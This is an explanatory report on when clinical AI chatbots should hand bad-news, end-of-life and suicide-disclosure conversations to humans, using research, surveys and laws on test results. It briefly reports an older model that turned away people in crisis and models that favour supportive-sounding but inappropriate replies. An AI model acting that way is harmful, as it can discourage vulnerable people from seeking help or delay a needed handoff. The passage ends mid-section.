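# When a clinical AI should hand emotionally high-stakes conversations to a human

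## Which conversations are at issue, and what is a handoff?

A clinical AI is an AI system that talks with patients about their health. The term covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT, consumer health products, mental-health apps, and tools that hospitals and clinics run for their own patients. A handoff is any step that brings a human into such a conversation or passes responsibility for the patient to a human. Escalation judgment is the skill of deciding whether to hand off, how urgently, and to whom.

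*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* cites an estimate from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, that about 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health and that tens of millions of users ask a health question each day. Most of those questions need no handoff. The difficult conversations are those in which a patient learns of a serious diagnosis, weighs a decision about the end of life, or discloses thoughts of suicide.

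### Three kinds of conversation

The first kind of conversation involves bad news. Suppose a 58-year-old woman sees her biopsy report in her hospital's online portal on a Friday evening, when her surgeon's office is closed until Monday. She pastes the report into a chatbot and asks what "invasive carcinoma" means. The chatbot explains that it means a cancer that has grown into the surrounding tissue. She writes back, "So I have cancer?"

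In the second kind of conversation, a decision is pending. A man writes that his father has been on a ventilator since a stroke and that the doctors want to know by tomorrow whether to continue. The chatbot asks what his father used to say about depending so heavily on machines. "He said never," the son answers, "but he said it about other people. What would you do?" The son is a surrogate, the person who makes decisions for a patient who can't. The doctors have invited him to a goals-of-care conversation, where they discuss what a seriously ill person values in order to decide which treatments to give or stop.

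The third kind is a crisis disclosure, a direct or indirect statement that the speaker may be in danger of suicide or self-harm. It may come up in a conversation about something else. For example, a man asks for help with a job application at two in the morning, and after several drafts remarks that his family would do better without him. The chatbot asks directly whether he is thinking of ending his life, and he writes, "Sometimes. Not tonight." Suicidal ideation, the clinical term for thoughts of ending one's life, ranges from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts with a plan and intent. The chatbot cannot tell from these answers where he falls in that range.

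| | Bad news | End-of-life decision | Disclosure of suicidality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the conversation | The patient, once a result arrives; a provider's own tool could also start it | Often the treating team raises the question, and the patient or surrogate takes it to the AI | The person, sometimes midway through another subject |
| How fast harm can follow | Distress at once; medical harm over days or weeks, if the patient misreads the result or misses follow-up | Hours to months, at the pace of the illness, and often beyond repair | Minutes to hours |
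| Is a clinician already responsible? | Usually, the one who ordered the test | Usually, the treating team | Often nobody, or a clinician who does not know |
| Does the decision have legal force? | No | Yes; a valid refusal of treatment can bind the clinicians | No, though a disclosure can lead to involuntary admission |

For the woman with the biopsy report and the son at the bedside, the obvious person to take over is the clinician who ordered the test or runs the ward. The open questions are how soon that clinician can be reached and how much the AI should say in the meantime. The man with the job application may have no such person. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, notes that by some counts more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. It also points out that a person can move toward crisis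 and back toward stability within a single conversation, so a referral that takes effect next week may come too late.

Aor clinician may also not know that their patient is suicidal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, but her mother told NPR that her therapist had no idea she was suicidal. Checking only whether she was "in care" would have wrongly suggested that she didn't need a handoff.

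These kinds of conversation also overlap. A dying patient who writes "I want this to be over" may be expressing a view about treatment, which should go to the palliative team, or making a crisis disclosure, or both. A frightening diagnosis can lead to either. A clinical AI therefore cannot classify a conversation only at the start and apply the same rule throughout.

### Who stands behind the system

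What a clinical AI can do about any of this depends on whether it has a human to hand over to.

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini ordinarily has no clinician behind it, though company staff may review conversations that software has flagged. When Saltz and Leibowicz surveyed the large AI companies' public policies in early 2026, they knew of no company that passed cases of suicide or self-harm to the police or to direct human support. The companies referred users to outside services instead. However, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) told parents of teenagers that they might be notified if the company's system and reviewers detected possible signs of serious self-harm. It also mentioned sharing information with emergency responders.

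Consumer health products, such as symptom checkers and health assistants, vary more. Some let patients pay to reach a doctor, while others end by advising them to see one. The two can look alike to the patient.

Mental-health apps vary in the same way, though their makers can expect crisis disclosures from the start. Some apps include clinicians who can step in. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* is a prospective study of one such chatbot. An app without clinicians is in the same position as a general chatbot when a user is in danger, even if it was designed for people in distress.

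A provider-run tool has the most support for a handoff. The hospital or clinic employs people who can take over, already owes the patient a duty of care, and holds the patient's record. The record matters particularly for suicide risk. Saltz and Leibowicz describe past attempts and past self-injury as the most reliable indicators of future risk, and observe that most AI systems have no access to that history. A general chatbot has only what the person chooses to type. The provider-run tool's weakness is that it may answer all night but hand over to a clinic that closes at five.

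### Forms of handoff, from least to most intrusive

The least intrusive form is signposting, which means giving the person a helpline number or link and leaving them to make contact. It barely counts as a handoff, because no human is involved unless the person reaches out. Signposting leaves the person in full control and costs almost nothing, and nearly all the large AI companies do it. The NPR report shows its limits. ChatGPT recommended 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, to Rottenberg, and it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need to be connected to a human who is trained in risk assessment and can get them to care.

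A warm handoff provides that connection. The first party stays until the human has taken over and passes on what is already known, so the person does not have to start over with a stranger. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. That research compared how human providers refer patients, and Saltz and Leibowicz leave open whether a chatbot can make a warm handoff.

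In the next kind of handoff, a clinician takes over the conversation. A nurse or counselor begins answering in place of the AI, and the person may not have to do anything, even change screens. The person has less control over this kind of handoff, because they chose to talk to a machine and now a human is reading what they write, and may also add an entry to their medical record. It also requires a clinician on duty, which rules it out for most general chatbots.

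Further along the range of handoffs, human reviewers read a flagged conversation and alert a third party, such as a parent or, under the feature in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult whom the user has named in advance. The alert reaches someone who can check on the user in person, but it also discloses something the user may have told no one. It can go out only after the reviewers have read the conversation, which may be too late. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, describes in its summary a tiny group that cannot keep up.

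In emergency dispatch, the most intrusive form of handoff, someone sends an ambulance or the police to the person, with or without their consent. Crisis lines do this when they judge the danger imminent, a practice known as active rescue. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with lived experience that it can be fraught, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

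How far up this order to go depends on how the person will react as well as on how serious the case is. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) combined an analysis of Reddit posts with a survey of 202 people who had recent mental health problems. Respondents had most often turned to AI because they thought that confiding in a person would burden someone they loved, expose them to judgment, or set off consequences they could not control. Lack of access to care was not the main reason. An alert to a relative creates the burden they wanted to avoid, and dispatch sets off consequences they cannot control. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists handoff as an unsolved design problem because some users would rather keep talking to the AI.

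### How many people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs in their chats that they may be planning or intending suicide. This is the most widely used figure for how common such conversations are.

OpenAI counted people rather than conversations, and the same person may appear in more than one week, so the weekly figures do not add up to a yearly total. It counted only explicit indicators of planning or intent, so the man who remarked that his family would do better without him would probably not be included. A second estimate in the same announcement is broader, covering explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent, but it is a share of messages (0.05%), so it cannot be compared directly with the first. The company called this an initial analysis and warned that, because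 these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly affect the result.

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026, and NPR multiplied that by the October 2025 rate to get over 1.35 million people a week. By late September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave its "collective" weekly users as 1.2 billion, which would mean about 1.8 million people if the rate had held. There is no strong reason to think it has held exactly, because the models and the mix of people using them have both changed since October 2025.

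OpenAI has been slower to update the rate than the user count. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) calls high-risk situations rare but gives no new prevalence figure, and NPR was still using the 0.15% figure in August. Outside researchers have begun to study prevalence themselves. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that existing estimates range from 0.01% of messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania to 72% of teenagers having used chatbots as "companions". They suggest that these figures may measure different things. According to a summary by the clinical reference service epocrates, they recommend reporting crisis conversations, clinically framed requests for help, and general emotional use separately, and call for reliable detection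 and escalation safeguards only for the crisis category.

None of these figures covers the other two kinds of conversation. The 5% of messages about health counts messages like those from the woman with the biopsy report together with questions about sprained ankles.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any system that decides when to hand a conversation to a human will sometimes miss a person who needs a handoff and sometimes flag a person who does not. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and it matters most to whoever has to act on the flag.

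When true cases are rare, the positive predictive value can be low even for a very good test. Take a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) truly have suicidal plans or intent, and an imaginary detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 1,350 of the 1,500 and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the remaining 998,500, which is 9,985 people. In general:

positive predictive value = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)

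Here, 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are correct, or about 12%. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share only to 13%, but cutting the false-positive rate to one in a thousand would raise it to 57%. Across 1.2 billion users, the original detector would produce some 12 million false flags a week, far more than any team of reviewers could read.

OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, using "precision" for positive predictive value and "recall" for sensitivity, and accepts some false positives to get useful recall. False positives could also inflate its own 0.15% estimate. If its detection wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, or 0.1%, those errors would make up two-thirds of the estimate unless OpenAI corrected for them. Missed cases would lower the estimate. The announcement gives no error rate for the detection, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

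All of this assumes agreement on what counts as a true case. Correctly detecting that someone has suicidal thoughts does little to predict what that person will do. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. For a handoff, it is more useful to detect need, meaning whether the person would be better off with a human now.

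After flagging a conversation, the system must also choose how urgent a response to recommend. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the case needs, as when a person in immediate danger receives only a link. Over-triage means recommending more urgent care than needed, such as sending the woman with the biopsy report to an emergency department on Friday night, or sending the police to a man who has a passing wish to be dead and no plan. The harm from over-triage depends heavily on the form of handoff. An unneeded helpline number causes a moment's irritation, but an unneeded police visit may teach the person never to mention suicidal thoughts again, to a machine or to anyone else.

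## What does a human add that an AI does not?

A handoff takes a clinician's time and may leave the patient with less privacy and less trust. It is worthwhile only if the human can give the patient something the AI cannot. People disagree about what that is, and their answers lead to different rules for when to hand over.

### Four positions

On the humans-only view, some conversations belong to people, however skilled AI becomes. Telling a woman that her cancer has spread might be one. A defender of this view can grant that the AI would choose better words than a tired surgeon, and still argue that someone facing death deserves another person's attention, much as someone who has been wronged deserves an apology from whoever did it and gains little from a better-written one by a stranger. Higher test scores for AI replies don't refute this argument, because it doesn't depend on the replies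 being bad.

The risk-threshold view is that the AI should handle ordinary distress and hand over to a human when a mistake could be fatal. No health system could put a clinician into every unhappy conversation, and a crisis counselor who spends an hour with someone sad about a breakup has less time for someone who may die that night. This approach requires a reliable way to tell when a mistake could be fatal. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, found that chatbots agreed adequately with clinical benchmarks at the extremes of risk but failed systematically at intermediate levels, where a threshold would usually be set.

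On the patient-choice view, the patient should decide whether a human takes over the conversation. Adults choose whom to confide in, and a competent patient may refuse even life-saving treatment, so it is hard to see what entitles a chatbot to overrule someone who would rather not talk to a nurse. A practical concern is that someone who confides in a chatbot and then finds a stranger reading the conversation may not confide again.

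Under the side-by-side view, the AI would stay in the conversation after a human joins. The patient has already told the AI a good deal and may have found it easier to talk to than a person. If the AI stays, the patient doesn't have to start over or wait alone for the human to arrive.

### Acting, and answering for it

Suppose the man who said his family would be better off without him turns out to have a suicide plan. An AI can keep talking to him, but a clinician can also see him that afternoon, change his medication, ask his wife to stay with him, find him a hospital bed, and phone him the next day.

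A hospital could give its own AI some of this power to act, such as booking the appointment or paging the psychiatrist on call, but someone would still have to come to the ward or the house. Not every human has this power either. A volunteer on a distant text line can listen, and can send the police in an emergency, but cannot prescribe or admit. If the patient needs something done, the handoff has to reach a person who can do it. The need for someone who can act is a good reason for the risk-threshold and side-by-side views. It gives very little support to the humans-only view, since a human could do all of these things while the AI did the talking.

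A clinician who decides that a suicidal patient can go home is personally accountable for that decision. A licensing board can require them to explain it, and a court can award damages. An AI has no license that a board could revoke. Families can sue the company that made it, and NPR reports that many AI companies face lawsuits over suicides that followed prolonged conversations with chatbots. But a lawsuit comes long after the conversation, and usually no individual at the company decided what the chatbot would tell the user.

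Accountability can also work against patients. A clinician who expects blame for a death, but none for a needless night in the hospital, has a reason to over-triage. A named person should probably be responsible for how a clinical AI decides on handoffs and for the cases it gets wrong, but that person does not have to speak to every patient.

### Knowing the patient, and being in the room

Some patients already have a human who knows them. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK, aged 21 to 62, who reported diagnoses such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and used chatbots for support. One called talking to the AI superficial and "ephemeral", whereas a regular therapist was "putting pieces of things together". Another said that a therapist, unlike ChatGPT, can return to a painful subject when the time is right.

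ChatGPT's lack of continuity may be temporary, since other participants already relied on its memory of earlier conversations. Not every relationship with a clinician helps. One man described his therapist as a "cold fish" and found ChatGPT friendlier. In a crisis, the handoff often goes to someone who has no history with the patient.

The relationship probably matters more for the other two kinds of conversation. An oncologist who has treated a woman for two years may remember whether she wanted all the numbers or none last time. A family doctor may have heard the father now on the ventilator talk about dependence. But even people who know a patient well often misjudge what the patient would choose.

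A human can also be physically present. A doctor in the room can see that a patient has stopped taking anything in, and can wait. One of Purohit and Heuer's participants said there was "nothing more powerful" or "more challenging" than expressing everything to someone face to face for half an hour. Some people type to a machine instead partly because talking face to face is challenging.

Most handoffs do not provide physical presence. A helpline counselor talks to the patient by phone or text, and a nurse who takes over a chat types to her. For the woman with the biopsy report, presence is a reason to get her into her surgeon's office early on Monday, but a much weaker reason to transfer her on Friday night to a nurse she has never met.

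### Being understood by someone who can suffer

Many people feel that comfort means more when it comes from someone who could be in their place. *Tool or Companion?* separates cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Either can lead to concern, which is the wish to help. A language model can use patterns learned from text to produce sentences that express all three. On one view, this cannot be real empathy, however authentic it looks.

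When empathy is judged from written words alone, AI already scores higher than many doctors. Healio's *AI has ‘promising utility’ to give high-quality, empathetic answers to patient questions* (2024) reports a *JAMA Oncology* study that used 200 cancer questions from a Reddit forum where physicians answer the public. Three chatbots answered the same questions, and blinded attending physicians scored all the replies from 1 to 5. The best chatbot averaged 3.62 for empathy, against 2.43 for the physicians on the forum. All three chatbots scored higher than the physicians on both empathy and quality. An earlier study by Ayers and colleagues (2023), which Healio also mentions, found the same advantage in empathy on general medical questions.

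That gap may overstate the chatbots' advantage. They were asked for replies of about 125 words, the physicians' average, but the best chatbot averaged 198, and a longer reply has more room for kindness. The physicians were also answering strangers on the internet. Other physicians scored the replies, so we don't know how a frightened patient would have felt reading them.

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which had 556 participants, raters also found AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. The psychologist Mark Thornton compares this to the "wisdom of the crowd", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. A model learns from billions of words in which people consoled each other, so its reply is a sort of average of theirs, and an average is often better than most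 of the individual replies that go into it.

How heard people feel depends partly on who they think is replying. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a situation in their lives, then sent each a reply from either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. They matched the AI replies to the human ones in length, and labeled replies as human or AI independently of their true source. The AI replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly canceled out, according to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. The human writers had no training, according to USC, the researchers' university, so the study compared AI with ordinary people rather than counselors.

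Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested how labeling a reply as human or AI affects the way people receive it, across nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, people wrote about a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from another participant and the other half that it came from an AI. People who believed a human had written to them rated the reply as more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen rating from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

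The effect was 0.43 on a second measure, which covered mutual warmth and trust. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment at Stanford with a newer model and 272 participants, and found effects of 0.47 and 0.37. In the replication, the label made no significant difference to how well people felt the writer had understood them, but it lowered their sense that the writer shared their feelings and cared. Rubin and colleagues likewise traced the effect mainly to replies that emphasized shared feeling and care.

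The label effect is real but moderate. People's choices show a stronger preference for human empathy, as in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. ScienceBlog reports that some of Rubin and colleagues' participants would wait days or even weeks for a human reply rather than take an immediate AI reply. These participants were writing about ordinary emotional events, but a person in a suicidal crisis may not be able to wait even overnight.

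These experiments cannot settle whether the humans-only view is right, because they measure what people feel when they falsely believe that a human wrote to them. Nobody who holds that view would accept that a convincing lie is as good as human empathy, even if it produced the same feeling. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to the psychologist Anat Perry, argues that a mother's empathy does not become worthless because her child doubts it. Similarly, it argues, people's present attitudes to AI do not prove that AI empathy has no value, and those attitudes can change. But if the value of empathy does not depend on what the recipient believes, AI empathy might still lack that value even if everyone came to trust the AI.

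The label effect is also evidence against the side-by-side view. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared advice under three labels. People rated advice labelled "human" as more empathic than advice labelled "AI" (*d* = 0.27) or "human + AI" (*d* = 0.26), and the combined label did no better than "AI" alone. On this evidence, if patients can see that a doctor had AI help with a message, they may find it no more empathic than one from an AI.

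Yet AI help with wording can be useful. *Human 2.0?* describes a randomized trial in which an AI suggested wording to people replying to someone in need of support. Their replies were more empathic than a control group's, especially among people who had found it hard to express empathy. One way to keep the benefits of both AI help and human authorship would be for the AI to brief the human and keep the record while the human writes to the patient in their own words.

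### What people tell machines

A human listener can also be a disadvantage, because people hide things from each other. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, had people answer personal questions from a virtual interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a person was controlling it and others that it ran automatically. Those who thought no human was involved reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, tried less hard to make a good impression, and showed more sadness.

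Purohit and Heuer's interviews suggest that this carries over to today's chatbots. Eleven of the 20 participants cited the absence of judgment as a reason to use one. One participant had "actively withheld information" from a therapist but felt freer to share with ChatGPT. He also talked to it every day while supporting his father through cancer, because he did not want to burden him. Another participant could ask Microsoft's Copilot about sexual anxiety but found it very hard to raise with a doctor.

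Talking to an AI may do some good. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarizes another experiment, in which a 25-minute conversation about feelings brought participants emotional and psychological benefits whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI.

Laura Reiley believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, from opening up to other people. Rottenberg confided in a ChatGPT therapist named Harry but not in her human therapist. Her therapist, parents and best friend did not know that she was suicidal. Reiley learned of the conversations only months after her daughter's death, when the friend asked to look at Rottenberg's laptop. The log that Reiley shared with NPR runs to nearly 1,800 pages.

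That may be true, but one case cannot show it. Without the chatbot, Rottenberg might have told a friend or no one. Either way, only the AI had the information. The easier people find it to confide in a machine, the more often it will be the only one able to start a handoff.

Most of Purohit and Heuer's participants said they would want a human. Nine said they would not use AI for a crisis or severe trauma. One woman, imagining herself actively suicidal, said, "I would need immediate help and support from a human." Another participant found ChatGPT useful when feeling "off" but would not use it when in despair.

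These were predictions, though, by people well enough to sit through an hour's interview. The researchers also excluded people with diagnoses such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Someone in crisis may choose differently, as Rottenberg did. The woman who said she would need a human also worried about people who are suicidal and "don't have the insight to accept" it.

The main difficulty for the patient-choice view is that a patient may choose differently in a crisis than on a calm day. One answer is to ask in advance. Some participants wanted an arrangement like this. One liked the idea that ChatGPT could tell a therapist how she was really feeling, and another suggested that a care provider could recommend the AI and review the conversations. If the patient consents beforehand, the side-by-side view and the patient-choice view lead to much the same recommendation.

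How the AI suggests human help also matters. One participant told ChatGPT that she was very low, and found it "very helpful" when it told her to call her doctor. By contrast, *Between Help and Harm* describes an older OpenAI model that often told people who disclosed a crisis that it couldn't provide the help they needed. Replies like that may put people off seeking help at all.

### How good is the human who takes over?

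Some people are much better than others at knowing what to say in these conversations, but the case for a handoff often assumes that the human will have this skill. A standard test of it is the revised Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2), which trainers use with mental health professionals. It has 24 scenarios, each with a remark by a suicidal or depressed person and two possible replies by a helper. In one scenario, the person says that nobody cares whether they live or die. In the first reply, the helper observes that they sound isolated, and in the second, the helper asks why they think no one cares anymore.

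The person taking the test rates each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score measures how far those ratings are from the average ratings of a panel of suicide experts:

SIRI-2 score = sum, over all replies, of |rating − expert average|

If the experts rate a reply +1.5 on average and a nurse rates it +3, that reply adds 1.5 to the nurse's score, where lower is better.

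In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) tested three chatbots in mid-2024 and compared their results with those of people in earlier studies.

| Who took the test | SIRI-2 score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| Master's-level counselors, US, after training | 41.0 |
| Clinical psychology doctoral students, US | 45.4 |
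| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Front-line health workers, UK, after training | 46.4 |
| Experienced crisis-line volunteers, Belgium | 47.5 |
| School staff, US, after training | 49.9 |
| School staff, US, before training | 52.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| Master's-level counselors, US, before training | 54.7 |
| Psychiatrists, Italy | 55.7 |
| Front-line health workers, UK, before training | 56.8 |
| General practitioners, Italy | 91.1 |

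The best of the three chatbots did better than any of the human groups, including counselors who had just finished training. The human scores come from different countries and decades, so small differences between rows mean little. General practitioners in Belgium, for example, scored 51.1, which was 40 points better than those in Italy. Comparisons before and after training are more reliable because they involve the same group. Training improved the counselors' score by almost 14 points and the school staff's by 3.

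All three chatbots overrated the replies, scoring them on average 0.6 to 0.9 points higher than the experts did. ChatGPT-4o gave the higher rating on 40 of 48 replies. McBain and colleagues also warn that judging replies is a different skill from holding a conversation. A model that can recognize a good reply in a list may not write one when talking to a person who keeps changing the subject.

Newer models are nearly too good for the test to measure. MachineWisdomAI's *Benchmarking Language Models for Clinical Safety* reports results from 27,000 responses by nine OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Scores, where lower is better, ranged from 84.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 19.5 for Claude Opus 4, well below the expert panel's own baseline of 32.5. At that level the test can no longer show whether one model is better than another. A more detailed prompt also improved the average score from 50.2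 to 41.0, nearly as much as training had helped the British health workers.

However, when the experts considered a reply inappropriate, all nine models rated it higher than the experts did, particularly if it sounded supportive. A model with that bias might keep reassuring someone who needed to be handed to a human.

An untrained relative or teacher who takes over from a chatbot can stay with the person and drive them to a hospital, but may be worse than the chatbot at knowing what to say. The AI could still help by telling the relative or teacher what the person has disclosed and what to ask next.

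## Should an AI ever be the one to break bad news?

The best-known guide to giving bad news is SPIKES, a six-step protocol that Walter Baile and colleagues published in 2000 for cancer doctors. *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES* (McCollom and Tsang, 2026) describes how clinicians use each step and how patient portals, video visits and language models have changed the work. An AI can do much of the talking that SPIKES calls for, but it does worst where the clinician has to notice or arrange something outside the conversation.

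| Step | What the clinician does | What an AI can do | What an AI can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Finds a quiet room, sits down, brings in family, silences phones | Ask whether the patient is alone and whether this is a good moment | Choose the place, or bring anyone into the room |
| Perception | Asks what the patient already understands | Ask the same thing and correct a misreading | See from her face that she has understood less than she says |
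| Invitation | Asks how much the patient wants to know | Ask, then give details in stages over several days | Take back what she has already read |
| Knowledge | Warns that bad news is coming, then gives it in plain words and small pieces | Explain at any level of difficulty, as often as she asks | Examine her, or know what her surgeon has in mind |
| Emotion | Names the feeling, stays quiet, offers comfort | Acknowledge fear or anger in words | Sit with her, or notice that she has stopped taking anything in |
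| Strategy and summary | Agrees on a plan with the patient | List the usual next steps and questions to ask | Commit a doctor to the plan |

Patients can read bad news in a bad setting before they talk to anyone. In *The diagnosis came before the doctor called*, Reynolds (2026) describes being stopped at a traffic light when his phone buzzed with a test result. He opened the hospital portal and read "clinically significant prostate cancer likely" while the cars behind him honked. A doctor on the phone could have asked whether he was driving. A chatbot could have asked too, but only if he had gone to it before opening the result.

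Using silence well is also harder for an AI. After giving a cancer diagnosis, a clinician stops talking because a frightened person takes in little of what comes next. A chatbot falls silent after every reply, but it can't tell whether the patient is crying, calling a relative or asleep.

The evidence that SPIKES helps patients is weak. According to the medical news site MDedge, the protocol's recommendations rest mainly on expert opinion, because researchers have struggled to measure how the steps affect patients. McCollom and Tsang cite studies in which training improved clinicians' performance, but a doctor or a chatbot can follow every step perfectly and still leave the patient distressed or confused.

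### When no human calls first

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law from 2016, prohibits "information blocking", or interfering with patients' access to their own electronic records. Before this ban took effect in April 2021, many hospitals held back results that might frighten or mislead, such as a biopsy that suggested cancer, until a clinician could talk to the patient. Hospitals now generally post results as soon as they are final. *Don't Worry, We'll Call You*, a 2026 viewpoint article, notes that hospitals routinely do this before the doctor who ordered the test has seen the results.

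*Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) estimates from a national survey that 58% of US adults with recent test results saw them in a portal before hearing from a clinician. Only 28% said anyone had given them a choice about this. Of those who looked first, about a third understood the results only fairly well or poorly.

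Most patients still want their test results immediately. Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, surveyed 8,139 patients and caregivers who had used portals at four US academic medical centers. About 96% wanted results released immediately even if no clinician had reviewed them, as did 95% of those whose results were not normal. After viewing their results, 16.5% of people whose results were not normal felt more worried, compared with 5.0% of people with normal results.

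These figures are weaker evidence about cancer than they seem. Three-quarters of the respondents who viewed results had had blood tests, and probably few learned of a life-threatening illness. Only 19% of the people who received the survey answered it, and most who did were white and well educated.

Suresh, Steitz and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results* that 4.6% of 13,898 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center felt more anxious after viewing their results. The odds of feeling more anxious were 55% higher for patients who had a test that could diagnose cancer, but not significantly higher for those with an abnormal result. Four in five of the patients who became more anxious still planned to open their next results immediately.

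People who have had cancer answer differently when the question is about a cancer diagnosis. UT Southwestern's *Should patients learn they have cancer from an online portal?* (2026) summarizes a survey of more than 2,400 of them, in which 75% preferred to hear it from their doctor, in person or by telemedicine. But Cancer Health (2026) reports that 54% of the 170 who had learned of their cancer through a portal would choose the portal again, though some of them may have liked portals to begin with. It also reports that 59% of the 170 were alone when they found out, and that 48% then searched the internet.

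The two sets of answers are compatible. A patient can want her doctor to call first and still object to a hospital keeping the result from her when the doctor doesn't call.

Waiting can do harm too. Kellermann, Wetterauer and colleagues (2025), in *The waiting room of uncertainty*, cite evidence that waiting for possible bad news can be more distressing than receiving it. They screened 1,020 articles for digital tools designed to support cancer patients during the wait and found none.

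### Laws that delay results

Kentucky, California and Texas have passed laws that allow or require a delay in releasing some test results to patients. Kentucky keeps certain results out of the patient's electronic record for 72 hours after they are final, unless the provider releases them sooner (Justia, *2025 Kentucky Revised Statutes*, 2025). The rule covers tests that could reveal genetic markers, and pathology and radiology reports with a reasonable likelihood of showing cancer. The Texas law took effect in September 2025 and bans electronic disclosure "before the third day after the date" on which results become final, as quoted by TMLT, a liability insurer for Texas doctors. The law exempts violators from liability.

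Doctors' groups have pushed for these laws. *States move to give patients more control over test results* (Robeznieks) describes a model bill from the American Medical Association and cites the association's own survey of 1,000 patients, 65% of whom wanted to speak to their physician before seeing life-changing results. Colorado's Senate passed a similar bill 29 to 5 in April 2026 and sent it to the House. The bill would delay results for three business days but let a patient ask for a particular result at once (Colorado General Assembly, *Sensitive Test Results in Health Care*, 2026).

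The wording of a delay rule affects how long a patient waits for her results. Suppose the laboratory finalizes the biopsy report of the woman from the first section on a Friday. Under the wording that TMLT quotes, a Texas portal could show it to her just after midnight on Monday, hours before her surgeon's office opens. Under the Colorado bill, she would wait until at least Wednesday. Either delay gives the surgeon time to call but does not ensure a call.

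Asking each patient in advance would be better than setting one delay for everyone. The commentary *A new cancer diagnosis is never good* (Rosenbloom, Steitz and DesRoches, 2026) points out that the Cures Act removes barriers to information that patients request, but does not require health systems to send every result automatically. A hospital could therefore ask a patient at the time of the biopsy how she wants to receive the result. That would move the invitation step of SPIKES to a calmer day, and an AI could easily ask the question. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a 2026 review, describes a Dutch portal where users could set their own delay. Most chose one day, and some later shortened it.

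*Don't Worry, We'll Call You* proposes a short, five-step conversation when the clinician orders the test, so that the patient knows she may see the result first. The proposal is sensible but largely untested. Steitz and colleagues found no significant link between worry and whether someone had explained the reason for a test beforehand, but explaining the reason for a test is different from preparing someone to read the result alone.

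### Does a human have to deliver the result?

No trial appears to have randomly assigned patients to hear a new cancer diagnosis from either an AI or a doctor. The closest evidence comes from genetics, where researchers have compared ways of telling people whether they carry a gene variant that could cause disease in them or their children.

Bradbury and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 970 people to hear hereditary cancer results from a genetic counselor by telephone or in person. Telephone disclosure was "non-inferior" for anxiety, meaning any disadvantage was smaller than a margin set in advance. It missed that standard for knowledge in the main analysis but met it when the researchers statistically estimated missing data. Another 208 people refused random assignment because they wanted to hear in person, so the trial provides little evidence about patients with a strong preference.

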